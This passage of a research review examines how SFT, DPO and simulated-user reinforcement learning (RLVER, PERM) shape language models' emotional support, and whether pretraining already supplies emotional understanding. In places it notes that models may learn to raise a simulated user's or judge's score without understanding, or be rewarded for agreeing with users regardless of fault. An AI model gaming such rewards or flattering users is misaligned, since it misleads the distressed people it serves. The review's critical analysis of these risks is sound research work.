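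The researchers started with Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and trained one version with SFT on the conversations and another with SFT followed by DPO. Their main automatic measure uses classifiers to estimate how empathetic a reply is and records the distance from the human reply to the same message, so lower scores are better. The average distance was 1.06 for the original Zephyr, 0.77 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. All of the improvement from DPO came from expressing an emotional reaction, where the distance fell from 0.95 to 0.59. The replies moved slightly away from the human ones on the other two components, interpreting the user's feelings and exploring them further, which have more to do with emotional reading than the first.

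DPO had a clearer effect on stock phrases. Across 2,540 test conversations, the SFT model began its replies with only 48 different words, while the DPO model used 256 and the human listeners 370. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

People with an education in psychology or social work then rated replies to 135 of the messages. They rated the DPO model's replies as more natural than the SFT model's, and as good or better on most other dimensions. But they overwhelmingly preferred Zephyr without any of this training. Its replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 63 for the DPO model, and Sotolar and colleagues point to a known bias towards longer answers. When the researchers prompted Zephyr to be brief, most of its advantage disappeared, although it still scored slightly higher on whether a reply suited the situation. The raters also scored the original human replies lower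 than the generated ones, so the training had moved the model towards replies that these raters didn't much like.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, wanted to transfer the empathy of large models to small ones that could run on a phone, so they took their preferred replies from stronger models. Their first dataset contains 2,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, each with a human reply, replies from four large models, and a human rating of every reply from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). When the human reply and a model's reply both scored 3, the researchers used both for SFT. When the human reply scored 1 or 2 and the model's scored 3, they used the pair for DPO, with the model's reply as the preferred one. In later versions of the experiment, GPT-4o rewrote an existing reply to make it more empathetic, and the original became the rejected reply.

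The small models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each trained model's replies with those of the model it started from. With the rewritten replies, SFT followed by DPO had a higher win rate than SFT alone in 47 of the 56 combinations of rewriting method, small model and judge. For Llama with GPT-4o as the judge, the average win rate rose from 71% to 79%, and the best version's rose from 76.0% to 92.8%.

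Of the studies that use reply pairs, this one gives the most consistent evidence that training on comparisons adds something beyond imitation alone. But the DPO stage also supplied more GPT-4o replies, and another round of SFT on those replies might have worked as well. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that no people rated the trained models.

It would also be fairly easy to pick out the preferred reply in their pairs without reading the messages, because it is always a large model's attempt to sound empathetic. In one message from the first dataset, someone says their bag split outside a Taco Bell and their food fell on the ground. A human reply that began "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" got the lowest rating, and GPT-4's reply, which began "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos", got the highest. A model trained on that pair would learn to write more like GPT-4, which may not suit everyone in that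 situation.

In two healthcare studies, the preferred and rejected answers were easy to tell apart. One of them, *Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025), describes models trained to help people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. For each of 1,000 questions, a language model was told to write two answers, a technical, rude and cold one to be rejected and a simple, short and sympathetic one to be preferred. After direct preference optimization (DPO), a model judge's empathy score rose from 0.696 to 0.725 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.707 to 0.756 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.522 to 0.720 for a DeepSeek model of similar size. (The paper's text gives a larger rise for Llama, from 0.71 to 0.83, which conflicts with its table.) Umucu and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did less well than DPO, but they don't report its scores, and they used no human raters.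 Chat models are rarely rude to carers, so learning to avoid rudeness may not have taught them much, which could explain why the two models with the highest initial scores gained so little.

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, report results for both SFT and DPO. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 50,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors so that the patient sounded afraid, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful and the doctor answered soothingly. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. SFT used the soothing answers as examples, while DPO used them as the preferred replies and the doctors' original answers, which were often very brief, as the rejected ones. Another language model scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the trained model's answers sounded. The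 average score was 0.54 before training, 0.64 after SFT and 0.67 after DPO. An instruction in the prompt also raised the score to 0.64 without this training, so SFT did no better than prompting on this measure.

DPO made the model's answers more comforting, but they shared fewer words with the doctors' answers than the SFT model's did. In one example, a patient describes burning and pins and needles in the feet, and asks whether a test could show if the nerves are dead or only damaged. The SFT model suggests a neurologist and a scan of the spine. The DPO model offers an appointment and unspecified treatments and tells the patient not to worry, but never answers the question about a test. Tsai and Chen attribute this to DPO's stronger emphasis on reassurance. The patient is frightened by not knowing the answer, so offering comfort without one is a misreading.

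### Imitation without comparisons

Good examples alone may not be enough either. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train eight small models, all with fewer than 5 billion parameters, on 6,000 dialogues from TIDE. This dataset contains 10,000 two-turn dialogues about post-traumatic stress disorder, featuring 500 invented clients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies for the models to imitate, and trauma psychologists helped design the clients and checked the dialogues.

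After training, the models' replies were slightly more similar to Claude's on most automatic measures, but people barely noticed an improvement. When 116 participants rated replies to six messages for empathy, the untrained version of a model had the higher average in 26 of the 48 comparisons and the trained version in 22. If training made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about two-thirds of the time.

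Training tended to improve replies to plain statements of distress, such as a message about a panic attack in a grocery store, but its results were less consistent for "I feel angry at her for leaving me." Ratings also varied by reader. Participants over 60 gave one Llama model an average of 3.66 out of 5, while younger ones gave it 3.51, and people with graduate degrees rated two of the Qwen models lower than others did. Both trained and untrained models gave stock advice, and the phrase "Have you considered joining a support group" appeared more than ten times.

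Advocates of preference-based training argue that this happens because an SFT example that mentions a support group makes the suggestion more likely, but doesn't teach the model which clients would find it tiresome. Raters could teach the model this by rejecting the suggestion in those clients' conversations. TIDE doesn't show that this would work, because BN and colleagues did not train the same models with DPO for comparison.

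### RLVER and its simulated users

A pair of replies covers a single turn, but emotional support usually takes several. Someone may want to be heard at first and want advice ten minutes later, by which time more sympathy would be an evasion. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, therefore gave a model practice in whole conversations. Their team at Tencent replaced both the raters and the learned reward model with a simulated user, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3. A training conversation goes like this:

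1. A script gives the simulated user a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the chat model does not see.
2. The user sends an opening message and the chat model replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, writes down the person's inner thoughts, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It then writes the user's next message to fit the new mood, the persona and the goal.
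5. The exchange continues until the user reaches the goal, the score falls to zero or ten turns have passed.
6. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the conversation.

The reward is $r=e_T/100$, where $e_T$ is the emotion score after the last turn, $T$. If the tenant were one of these users, her script might specify that she already has a housing adviser and wants to hear that losing the flat isn't her fault. A list of tenants' rights might lower her score from 40 to 30, and a question about her morning might then raise it to 50. If she ended on 80, the reward would be 0.8, even though the first reply had annoyed her.

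Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", a word that usually refers to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Here the score is still a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel. But it is easier to inspect than the single number from an ordinary reward model, because it follows from a scripted procedure and one can read the inner thoughts that justify each change.

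The scripts do test the ability to distinguish between users. The 500 training scenarios cover eight kinds of need, some of which conflict. In one kind, the user believes he did nothing wrong and wants agreement, while in another he hopes for help reflecting on the incident. Immediate agreement would please the first user and probably disappoint the second, so a model that treats them alike will lose reward with one of them. Telling these users apart is much closer to the problem of the two tenants than choosing between a polite reply and a rude one. However, in the first kind of scenario, which accounts for 66 of the 500, agreeing earns the reward whether or not the user was at fault.

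The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters. Some versions had to write out reasoning about the user's feelings and a strategy for the reply before each answer, and got no reward if they left this out. The researchers tested the models on the Sentient Benchmark, which has the same kind of simulated user. They prepared 100 new emotional support scenarios and a separate set of everyday chats. The score is the average emotion score at the end of the conversation.

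| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Emotional support | Ended at the top score | Ended below 10 | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVER | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The columns for conversations that ended at the top score or below 10 refer to emotional support. On that test, the best version scored close to GPT-4o (79.9) and the leader at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4). Both were much larger models, but neither had been trained with the simulator.

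Having the model write out its thoughts first added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives steadier improvement while PPO can reach a higher peak. The evidence for this is thin, partly because they elsewhere give GRPO with thinking a score of 77.7, which would cut PPO's lead from 7.2 points to 1.5. The test is also small. If final scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 100 conversations has a standard error of 3 points. That is far too little to explain a rise from 13.3 to 79.2, but enough to make a comparison between the two algorithms uncertain.

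The thinking step affected the content of replies as well as the score. Without it, models tended to settle on safe phrases that could be said to anyone, such as "I'm here for you". When a model judge graded the PPO versions on several skills, the one with thinking did best at identifying the user's main concern and responding to deeper feelings, while the one without it did best at offering practical solutions. The same reward can therefore produce different habits, some of which require little attention to the user.

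The specialised training did little harm to the model's other abilities. For PPO with thinking, the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 77.8 to 76.6, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 26.7 to 28.0. The score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as a minimum word count, fell from 70.4 to 68.6. The versions without thinking scored slightly higher on IFEval than the original model.

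The most relevant finding for emotional reading is how the effect of advice changed during training. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each reply, then calculated the average change in emotion score when a reply used each one. Early in training, advice lowered the score by about 4 points. By the end, the model trained using PPO with thinking still rarely gave advice, but the score tended to rise when it did. The researchers infer that the model had learned when and how to advise, which is hard to put into a rule.

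Another possible explanation is that a user who receives advice along with two sentences of praise feels better because of the praise. A single reply can contain several strategies, and the model was using far more praise and empathy by the end of training. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to check whether the model gave advice more often to users whose scripts called for it than to other users, which an average over all users cannot show.

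### How far the gains carry beyond the simulator

DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and the test scenarios covered the same eight kinds of need. A model could therefore raise its score by learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 responds well to when it plays someone sad. Wang and colleagues defend the measure by citing earlier work in which the emotion score correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That correlation is a good reason to use the score to compare models, but it can weaken once models are trained to raise the score, because they may learn to do so in ways unrelated to understanding.

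The everyday chats provide a partial check, because the users in them were not looking for emotional support. The Qwen model trained using PPO with thinking still improved on these chats, from 37.8 to 62.1, so it had learned more than how to console. But it scored 17 points lower on them than on emotional support, while GPT-4o scored about 80 on both tests. The Qwen model's near-tie with GPT-4o on the main test therefore partly reflects specialisation in emotional support.

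Another test used more reserved simulated users, who express fewer feelings and needs and accept fewer of the chat model's approaches. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with these users. A model trained only with reserved users did worse on the same test, scoring 44.7, and one without the thinking step scored 25.9. The researchers suggest that reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to discover what works. Real people in distress are often reserved too, so models may learn least from this method about the users who are hardest to read.

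RLVER's improvement was sixfold in one setting but less than two points on a different test with different judges. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench 3, where a language model grades replies to difficult social situations. It scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model's highest score in eight runs was 61.6, nearly the same as RLVER's.

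The two tests measure slightly different things, and the original model already scored 60 on EQ-Bench 3, so it had less room to improve there. Still, if RLVER had taught the model to read people in general, one would expect more of the gain to carry over. A better explanation may be that the original Qwen model had a specific weakness, such as responding to sadness with structured advice, that the simulated users penalise heavily and EQ-Bench 3 penalises less.

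### PERM and a reward for reading the situation

PERM addresses a weakness of any reward that depends only on the user's reaction, or only on how caring the reply sounds. The model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o mini grades the two parts on several criteria:

- Resonation, which applies to the analysis, covers whether the model has recognised the user's emotion, what caused it and what the user needs.
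- Expression applies to the reply, and covers whether it suits the emotion and avoids formulas such as "I feel you".
- Reception is an estimate of how the user would feel on reading the reply.
- A bystander score covers general quality, and falls if the reply is repetitive, long-winded or flattering.

With each score on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$r=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}+0.5\,(r_{\text{bys}}-1)$$

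where $r_{\text{res}}$, $r_{\text{exp}}$, $r_{\text{rec}}$ and $r_{\text{bys}}$ are the scores for resonation, expression, reception and the bystander's view. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which a single low score drags down. Suppose a model badly misjudges why the tenant is crying and gets 0.2 for resonation, but writes so tenderly that it gets full marks for everything else. An ordinary average of the first three scores would be 0.73. The harmonic mean is 0.43, so charm can't make up for a misreading. The second term is zero for a reply of perfect general quality and negative otherwise.

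This design comes closer than the others to rewarding a model for reading emotion rather than for sounding warm. But GPT-4o mini grades the analysis and the reply separately, so a model could write a perceptive analysis and then a reply that doesn't use it. The grades for expression and reception should discourage this, provided the grader detects that the reply doesn't meet the user's needs.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, to which GPT-4o had added personas and more background. They compared PERM with several other methods on EQ-Bench 3. Emotional reasoning and warmth are out of 20 in this table, and the overall score is out of 100:

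| Training | Emotional reasoning | Warmth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 10.4 | 60.1 |
| SFT on human replies | 8.0 | 5.4 | 38.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o mini's replies | 12.4 | 11.2 | 58.8 |
| RLVER | 12.9 | 11.5 | 61.8 |
| General-purpose reward model | 12.9 | 11.6 | 62.3 |
| PERM | 14.0 | 12.7 | 66.6 |

These results support rewards over imitation, but less strongly than they first appear to. SFT on human replies made the model much worse, and SFT on a stronger model's replies made it warmer without improving its emotional reasoning. However, the human replies, from EmpatheticDialogues, are poor examples. They average about 65 characters, and raters in the EmPO study had already scored them below replies from untuned Zephyr. SFT on long, careful replies by trained counsellors might do much better, and the table doesn't rule that out.

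Training with Skywork-Reward-V2, the general-purpose reward model, is the closest of these methods to ordinary RLHF because the model was not designed specifically to reward empathy. It raised the overall score by 2.2 points, slightly more than RLVER did, while PERM raised it by 6.5 points. Judging from these figures, ordinary preference-based training may improve replies to emotional messages a little, and a reward that specifically grades understanding may improve them more.

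All three reward-based methods in the table raised both warmth and emotional reasoning, but they raised warmth more. PERM raised warmth by 2.3 points and emotional reasoning by 1.6, while RLVER raised them by 1.1 and 0.5.

A language model also graded these replies, and it may share some biases with the one that supplied PERM's reward. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a user study in which people who didn't know which method had produced each reply preferred PERM's about 70% of the time. Wang, Ma and colleagues offer no such human evidence for RLVER, whose results rest on simulated users and model judges. The user study makes it unlikely that PERM merely learned to write replies that GPT-4o mini rates highly, but it doesn't show whether people chose PERM's replies because they showed a better understanding of the situation or because they sounded kinder.

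### What the starting model could already do

RLVER and PERM both began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that this earlier training contained very little about emotional support, so the improvement must come from their reward. They also found that starting from a model with some general conversational training worked better and faster than starting from one without it.

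Their argument rules out the explanation that someone had already trained Qwen to console people, but it doesn't show that RLVER taught the model to understand them. 500 scripted scenarios are very little material for learning what humiliation or grief is like compared with Qwen's pretraining data, though they could be enough to teach the model to use what it had already learned.

The low starting score fits this interpretation. The researchers plotted each model's style of reply during training, and the untrained model's replies were highly structured and aimed at solving the problem. A model that writes such replies to everyone will upset most of these simulated users even if it understands their messages. When training moved all four versions towards sympathetic conversation, the scores rose. To measure how much the untrained model already understood, researchers would have to ask it directly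 what each user felt and needed before judging its replies.

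## The case that pretraining supplies the understanding

A model predicts text about people better if it keeps track of how they feel. When a character in a story has just read an eviction notice, her next words depend on whether she is frightened, furious or relieved to be leaving. Pretraining data contains a vast number of such passages, so a base model may have learned what the tenant's message conveys before any rater compares two replies. If so, later training mainly makes it use that knowledge as an assistant. This would help explain how RLVER changed a model so much with only 500 scenarios. It would also make GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run a plausible explanation for its reply to the student.

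Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns of activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts, such as fear and desperation, and influence what the model writes. InfoQ (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that the patterns form in pretraining, because emotional context often helps predict human text, and that later training reuses them. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the pretrained version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished one and found that the model largely inherits the patterns from pretraining, while later training makes some, such as those for brooding and reflection, more active and others less. This supports the view that pretraining supplies the concepts, but it doesn't show how well either version would reply to someone in distress.

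*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) examines base models from other developers using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activity. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the emotion probes' average accuracy ranged from 29% on German drama to 55% on EmoEvent, an English dataset. The base model's activity carries some information about emotion, but far from enough to label every text correctly. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

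### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The general form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 along with their model LIMA. They held that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. Their evidence was that supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples turned a base model into a capable assistant. In a human study, LIMA's replies were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on using language models to summarise research.

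Lin and colleagues then got a base model to respond like an assistant without fine-tuning it. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of the task and a few examples before the user's message, and the model continues the text. If the hypothesis holds for emotional messages, a base model given a page of instructions and three sample conversations should answer the tenant about as well as a chat model does.

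Later work found limits to the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks such as mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but task performance kept rising with more examples because the models reasoned better. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues tested how much of an assistant's behaviour they could recover by changing only the last step of a base model, which turns its internal activity into word probabilities. This made the model safe and non-toxic, but it still fell short of the assistant on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

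Reading emotional context could count as either style or reasoning. Being gentle is a matter of style, like avoiding toxic language, and a model might learn it from 100 examples. Working out that a tenant who has already seen a housing adviser probably doesn't want more advice takes a step or two of reasoning, and that kind of skill kept improving with more examples in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments.

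Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides have partly been talking past each other, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring how much one has to add to a model before it performs a task well:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

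Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any prompt, training data or extra weights it contains. The complexity $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the required score. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

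That is true for some tasks. Without help, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The method can show that a short program exists, but it can't rule out a shorter one.

They also compared models before and after post-training, which covers all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. With the pretrained version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, their best score on the mathematics problems was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Part of this contrast may come from the post-training data, which included examples of the same task. Still, it suggests that pretraining can make a skill available while leaving it hard to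 use. Such a skill is not much more useful to the tenant than a missing one, because she won't send 600 kilobytes of examples with her message.

### Six checkpoints of one model

None of these experiments involved emotions. The best public evidence of when a model learns to understand emotions comes from developers who release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage of training. Two consecutive checkpoints share all training up to the first, so any difference between them must come from the stage in between, whereas GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o differed in pretraining, data and fine-tuning all at once. Olmo 3's checkpoints are particularly useful because its developers also published the training data and code.

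*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study from Pennsylvania State University, compares six checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked people and models to imagine being in each scenario and feeling a named emotion, then to rate it from 1 to 11 on 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant it was, how much effort it required and who was responsible. The researchers removed unreliable participants, leaving 41 people and an average of 3.7 ratings per question.

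The ratings turn each scenario into a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and each emotion into a cloud of points. The study measures

$$\text{separation}=\frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between the clouds for two different emotions, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two random halves of the same cloud. A high ratio means that the emotions are sharply distinct and that every case of guilt, say, looks much like every other. That isn't necessarily good. The ratio for people was 1.29, while eight finished models from various developers scored between 1.90 and 2.53.

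Base models are hard to question fairly, because they may continue a questionnaire instead of filling it in. The researchers therefore asked the Olmo checkpoints for a single number and took the rating to which the model gave the highest probability, whether or not it would actually have written a number. The results by stage were as follows:

| Checkpoint | Training just completed | How the model separates emotions |
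|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting general text | Less sharply than people |
| Midtraining | Text heavy in reasoning | The largest change, towards sharper categories |
| Base | Handling longer texts | Sharp categories already in place |
| SFT | Imitating example replies | No meaningful change |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected replies | No meaningful change |
| Final | Reinforcement learning | No meaningful change |

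Variation within each emotion was lower than in people at every stage, but the answers became more decisive after the base model. A base model might give a 40% probability to a rating of 8 and spread the rest over nearby ratings, while a chat model might give 95% to the same 8. Someone who read only the models' written answers could easily mistake this for better understanding, since the chat model would give the same answer nearly every time.

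The comparison measures separation and decisiveness, not how close the ratings came to people's. For the eight finished models, the researchers report an average distance from people's ratings of 3.45 on the same kind of scale, but that average can't show whether preference training moved the models closer to them or further away.

This is good evidence that preference training did not reorganise Olmo's concepts of emotion. It is weaker evidence that human writing supplied them in their final form, because the biggest change came from midtraining on reasoning-heavy text. DPO is the only stage in the table that trained on preferences between replies. The last stage rewarded the model for answering mathematics and coding problems correctly and for following exact instructions, so it wasn't RLHF.

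For the two tenants, the lack of variation within each emotion matters more than the separation between emotions. Both are frightened, and a model that treats fear as much the same in every case is likely to miss that one of them needs a decision by tonight. If that lack of variation is present from pretraining onwards, as it was in Olmo, where no later stage corrected it, then pretraining supplies an understanding of the typical case.

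The questions also named the emotion, so the models never had to infer it. When the researchers removed the name and let the eight finished models describe the feeling, a model judge matched the description to the intended emotion only 53% of the time on average. Many of the misses were close, such as frustration instead of anger, and some scenarios could reasonably produce either.

### Scores before and after post-training

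Understanding the tenant also means working out what she knows and wants, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested five base models from Meta and Mistral AI against their post-trained versions. Each question had two possible answers, A and B. The score is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter, as a share of the probability it gave to both, so a model that guesses gets about 0.5. Averaging their results over the five pairs gives this picture:

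| Type of question | Questions | Base models | Post-trained | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in a story | 20 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| What a speaker is hinting at | 14 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 4 of 5 |
| Irony | 24 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 4 of 5 |
| Acting without knowing a key fact | 80 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1 of 5 |
| Acting after being deceived | 80 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0 of 5 |

The questions about hints are the closest to emotional reading. In one, George arrives after a long, hot journey, Angela starts talking business, and he interrupts to complain about the trip. The correct answer is that he wants to rest first. Post-training helped here, which counts against the idea that a base model already has the whole skill. But there were only 14 such questions, and the base models did little better than chance even when asked which room an object was in at the start of a story. They could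 probably follow the story but had trouble with the format. Aoshima and Akiyama gave the base models no sample questions to show how the test worked, and they gave the post-trained models plain text without the conversational layout those models were trained on.

In the last type of question, Lisa buys a herbal tea whose label hides a toxic ingredient. The model has to predict what she will do, and the correct answer is that she drinks it, because she doesn't know about the ingredient. Most models favoured the answer that she returns it and reports the company, and post-training made this worse in all five pairs. One possible reason is that training an assistant to recommend responsible behaviour also makes it predict such behaviour. This error is unhelpful when a model is talking to someone in distress. If a tenant is frightened because she doesn't know that her landlord's notice may be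 invalid, a model that overlooks what she doesn't know will misjudge her.

Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, studied SFT alone. They fine-tuned four small models on about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with explanations, which a language model had written based on invented therapy conversations. They then tested the models on EmoBench, a set of emotional intelligence questions written by people. One part covers what someone feels and why, and the other covers what would be good to say or do.

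| Model | Understanding, before and after | Choosing a response, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5% → 15.5% | 40.5% → 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% → 21.5% | 13.0% → 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% → 29.0% | 68.0% → 68.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0% → 18.0% | 56.5% → 56.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 20.5% and 60.0% for Mistral after training, which conflicts with its table.) Llama's initial 13% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer, and much of its improvement probably came from learning how to take the test. Qwen and Gemma started with higher scores and gained nothing. This is roughly what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, since SFT helped the models that couldn't yet show what they had learned in pretraining. Mistral's improvement is harder to explain this way, because it already scored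 above chance on choosing a response and still gained 22 percentage points.

### From the quiz to the reply

A model can choose the right answer on EmoBench and still send the tenant eleven bullet points. Advocates of preference-based training can therefore accept almost everything in the Olmo comparison. They can grant that pretraining taught the model what fear is and that DPO didn't change that knowledge, and still maintain that preferences taught the model to act on it. Comparisons between replies directly train this step, which quizzes don't test.

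Settling this would require scoring supportive replies from the same model at the base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. No published study appears to do this.

The closest study is *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), which compares versions of a model that gives a form of psychotherapy. The researchers trained some versions with SFT, to imitate therapists' replies, and others with ORPO, which learns from comparisons between replies, as DPO does. On a scale of therapeutic empathy, the ORPO versions scored highest, at about 5.7. The ordinary instruction-following model, with neither kind of training, came next, and the SFT version that answered without first reasoning scored lowest, at 4.7. The advocates would expect this result, but the study starts from a model that already works as an assistant, so it doesn't show what the base model could have done with a good prompt.

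In other results for preference training, better replies came with more obvious changes, such as greater length or warmth. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025), a DPO model beat most of the alternatives at reducing simulated users' negative emotions, but it wrote 73 words per turn while the others wrote 20 to 25. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on feedback from online communities. A second round of DPO, with additional human preferences, improved the model modestly further. On a separate test of counselling replies, a model judge gave it the second-highest empathy score of the systems compared, 4.83. But it scored 0.74 below a much larger Llama model on specificity, or how far a reply addresses the particular person's situation. Specificity is closer to emotional reading than empathy scores are, and this model was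 stronger on empathy.

*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) classifies what the finished Olmo 3 7B did in 3,129 turns of simulated support conversations. As users' estimated distress rose, the share of turns in which the model expressed sympathy increased by 16 percentage points, and the share in which it gave advice fell by 12. It offered emotional validation in about 60 to 67% of turns however distressed the user was. Running the SFT and DPO checkpoints through the same conversations would show which stage produced the model's sensitivity to distress and which produced its fixed habit of validation.

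Defenders of the pretraining view can reply that if preference training only teaches a model to act on what it knows, a clear instruction should do much the same job. In Tsai and Chen's healthcare study, an instruction improved the comfort score as much as SFT did. However, an instruction to be comforting is easier to write than one that specifies when comfort is inappropriate.

### Dividing the credit

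Even with complete measurements at every stage, the question of how much of an improvement comes from RLHF may have no single answer. Suppose a reply suits the user only if the model reads the message correctly and then acts on that reading, and that the two are independent. Let better pretraining raise the chance of a correct reading from 40% to 80%, and let post-training raise the chance of acting on it from 20% to 70%. The share of suitable replies is then:

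| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker pretraining | 8% | 28% |
| Better pretraining | 16% | 56% |

The total gain is 48 points. If one counts the better pretraining first, it accounts for 8 of them and post-training for 40. If one counts post-training first, it accounts for 20 and the better pretraining for 28. Post-training's share, calculated from the same four numbers, is therefore 83% or 42% depending on the order.

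Comparing checkpoints from a single model always leads to the first kind of answer, because post-training always comes last. Post-training will look responsible for most of the improvement even where its effect depends heavily on earlier training. To fill in the rest of the table, researchers would have to apply the same post-training to a weaker and a stronger base model. The same problem arises between SFT and DPO, where the DPO stage often introduces new replies as well as a new method, as it did for Xie and colleagues.

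## Why chat models answer distress with numbered lists

Preference-based training may itself teach chat models to answer distress with lists. Raters also judge answers to questions about exercise, tax and software, where a list is often easier to use than a paragraph. If they favour lists there, the model may learn to write lists in general, including to a tenant in tears. Advocates of this training expect it to remove the habit, because they expect raters to reject eleven bullet points sent to that tenant.

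### How the habit could spread from informational questions

A preference for lists that doesn't depend on the message is part of the reward term $b(y)$, so it makes lists more likely for every user. Suppose that 98% of the comparisons concern informational questions, and raters choose a list over a paragraph in 65.5% of them. The other 2% concern messages from upset users, and raters choose the list in only 30% of those. A reward model that treats all messages alike will fit the overall rate of 64.8%, which gives lists a reward advantage of 0.61. If the starting model sends upset users a list 30% of the time and $\beta=0.5$, training raises that rate to 59%, even though raters usually preferred paragraphs for these users. If the reward model had learned the exception, training would lower the rate to 7%.

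Most of these numbers are invented, but the 65.5% comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two replies was a list, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time.

A reward model built on a large language model can presumably detect that someone is crying, but this training does little to make the score depend on it. In the example, learning the exception lowers the average loss only from 0.649 to 0.644. Learning to judge programming answers slightly better might lower it by more. If upset users supplied 20% of the comparisons, the reduction would be about eight times as large, so the mix of messages matters as well as the raters' preferences.

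### A hundred pairs can be enough

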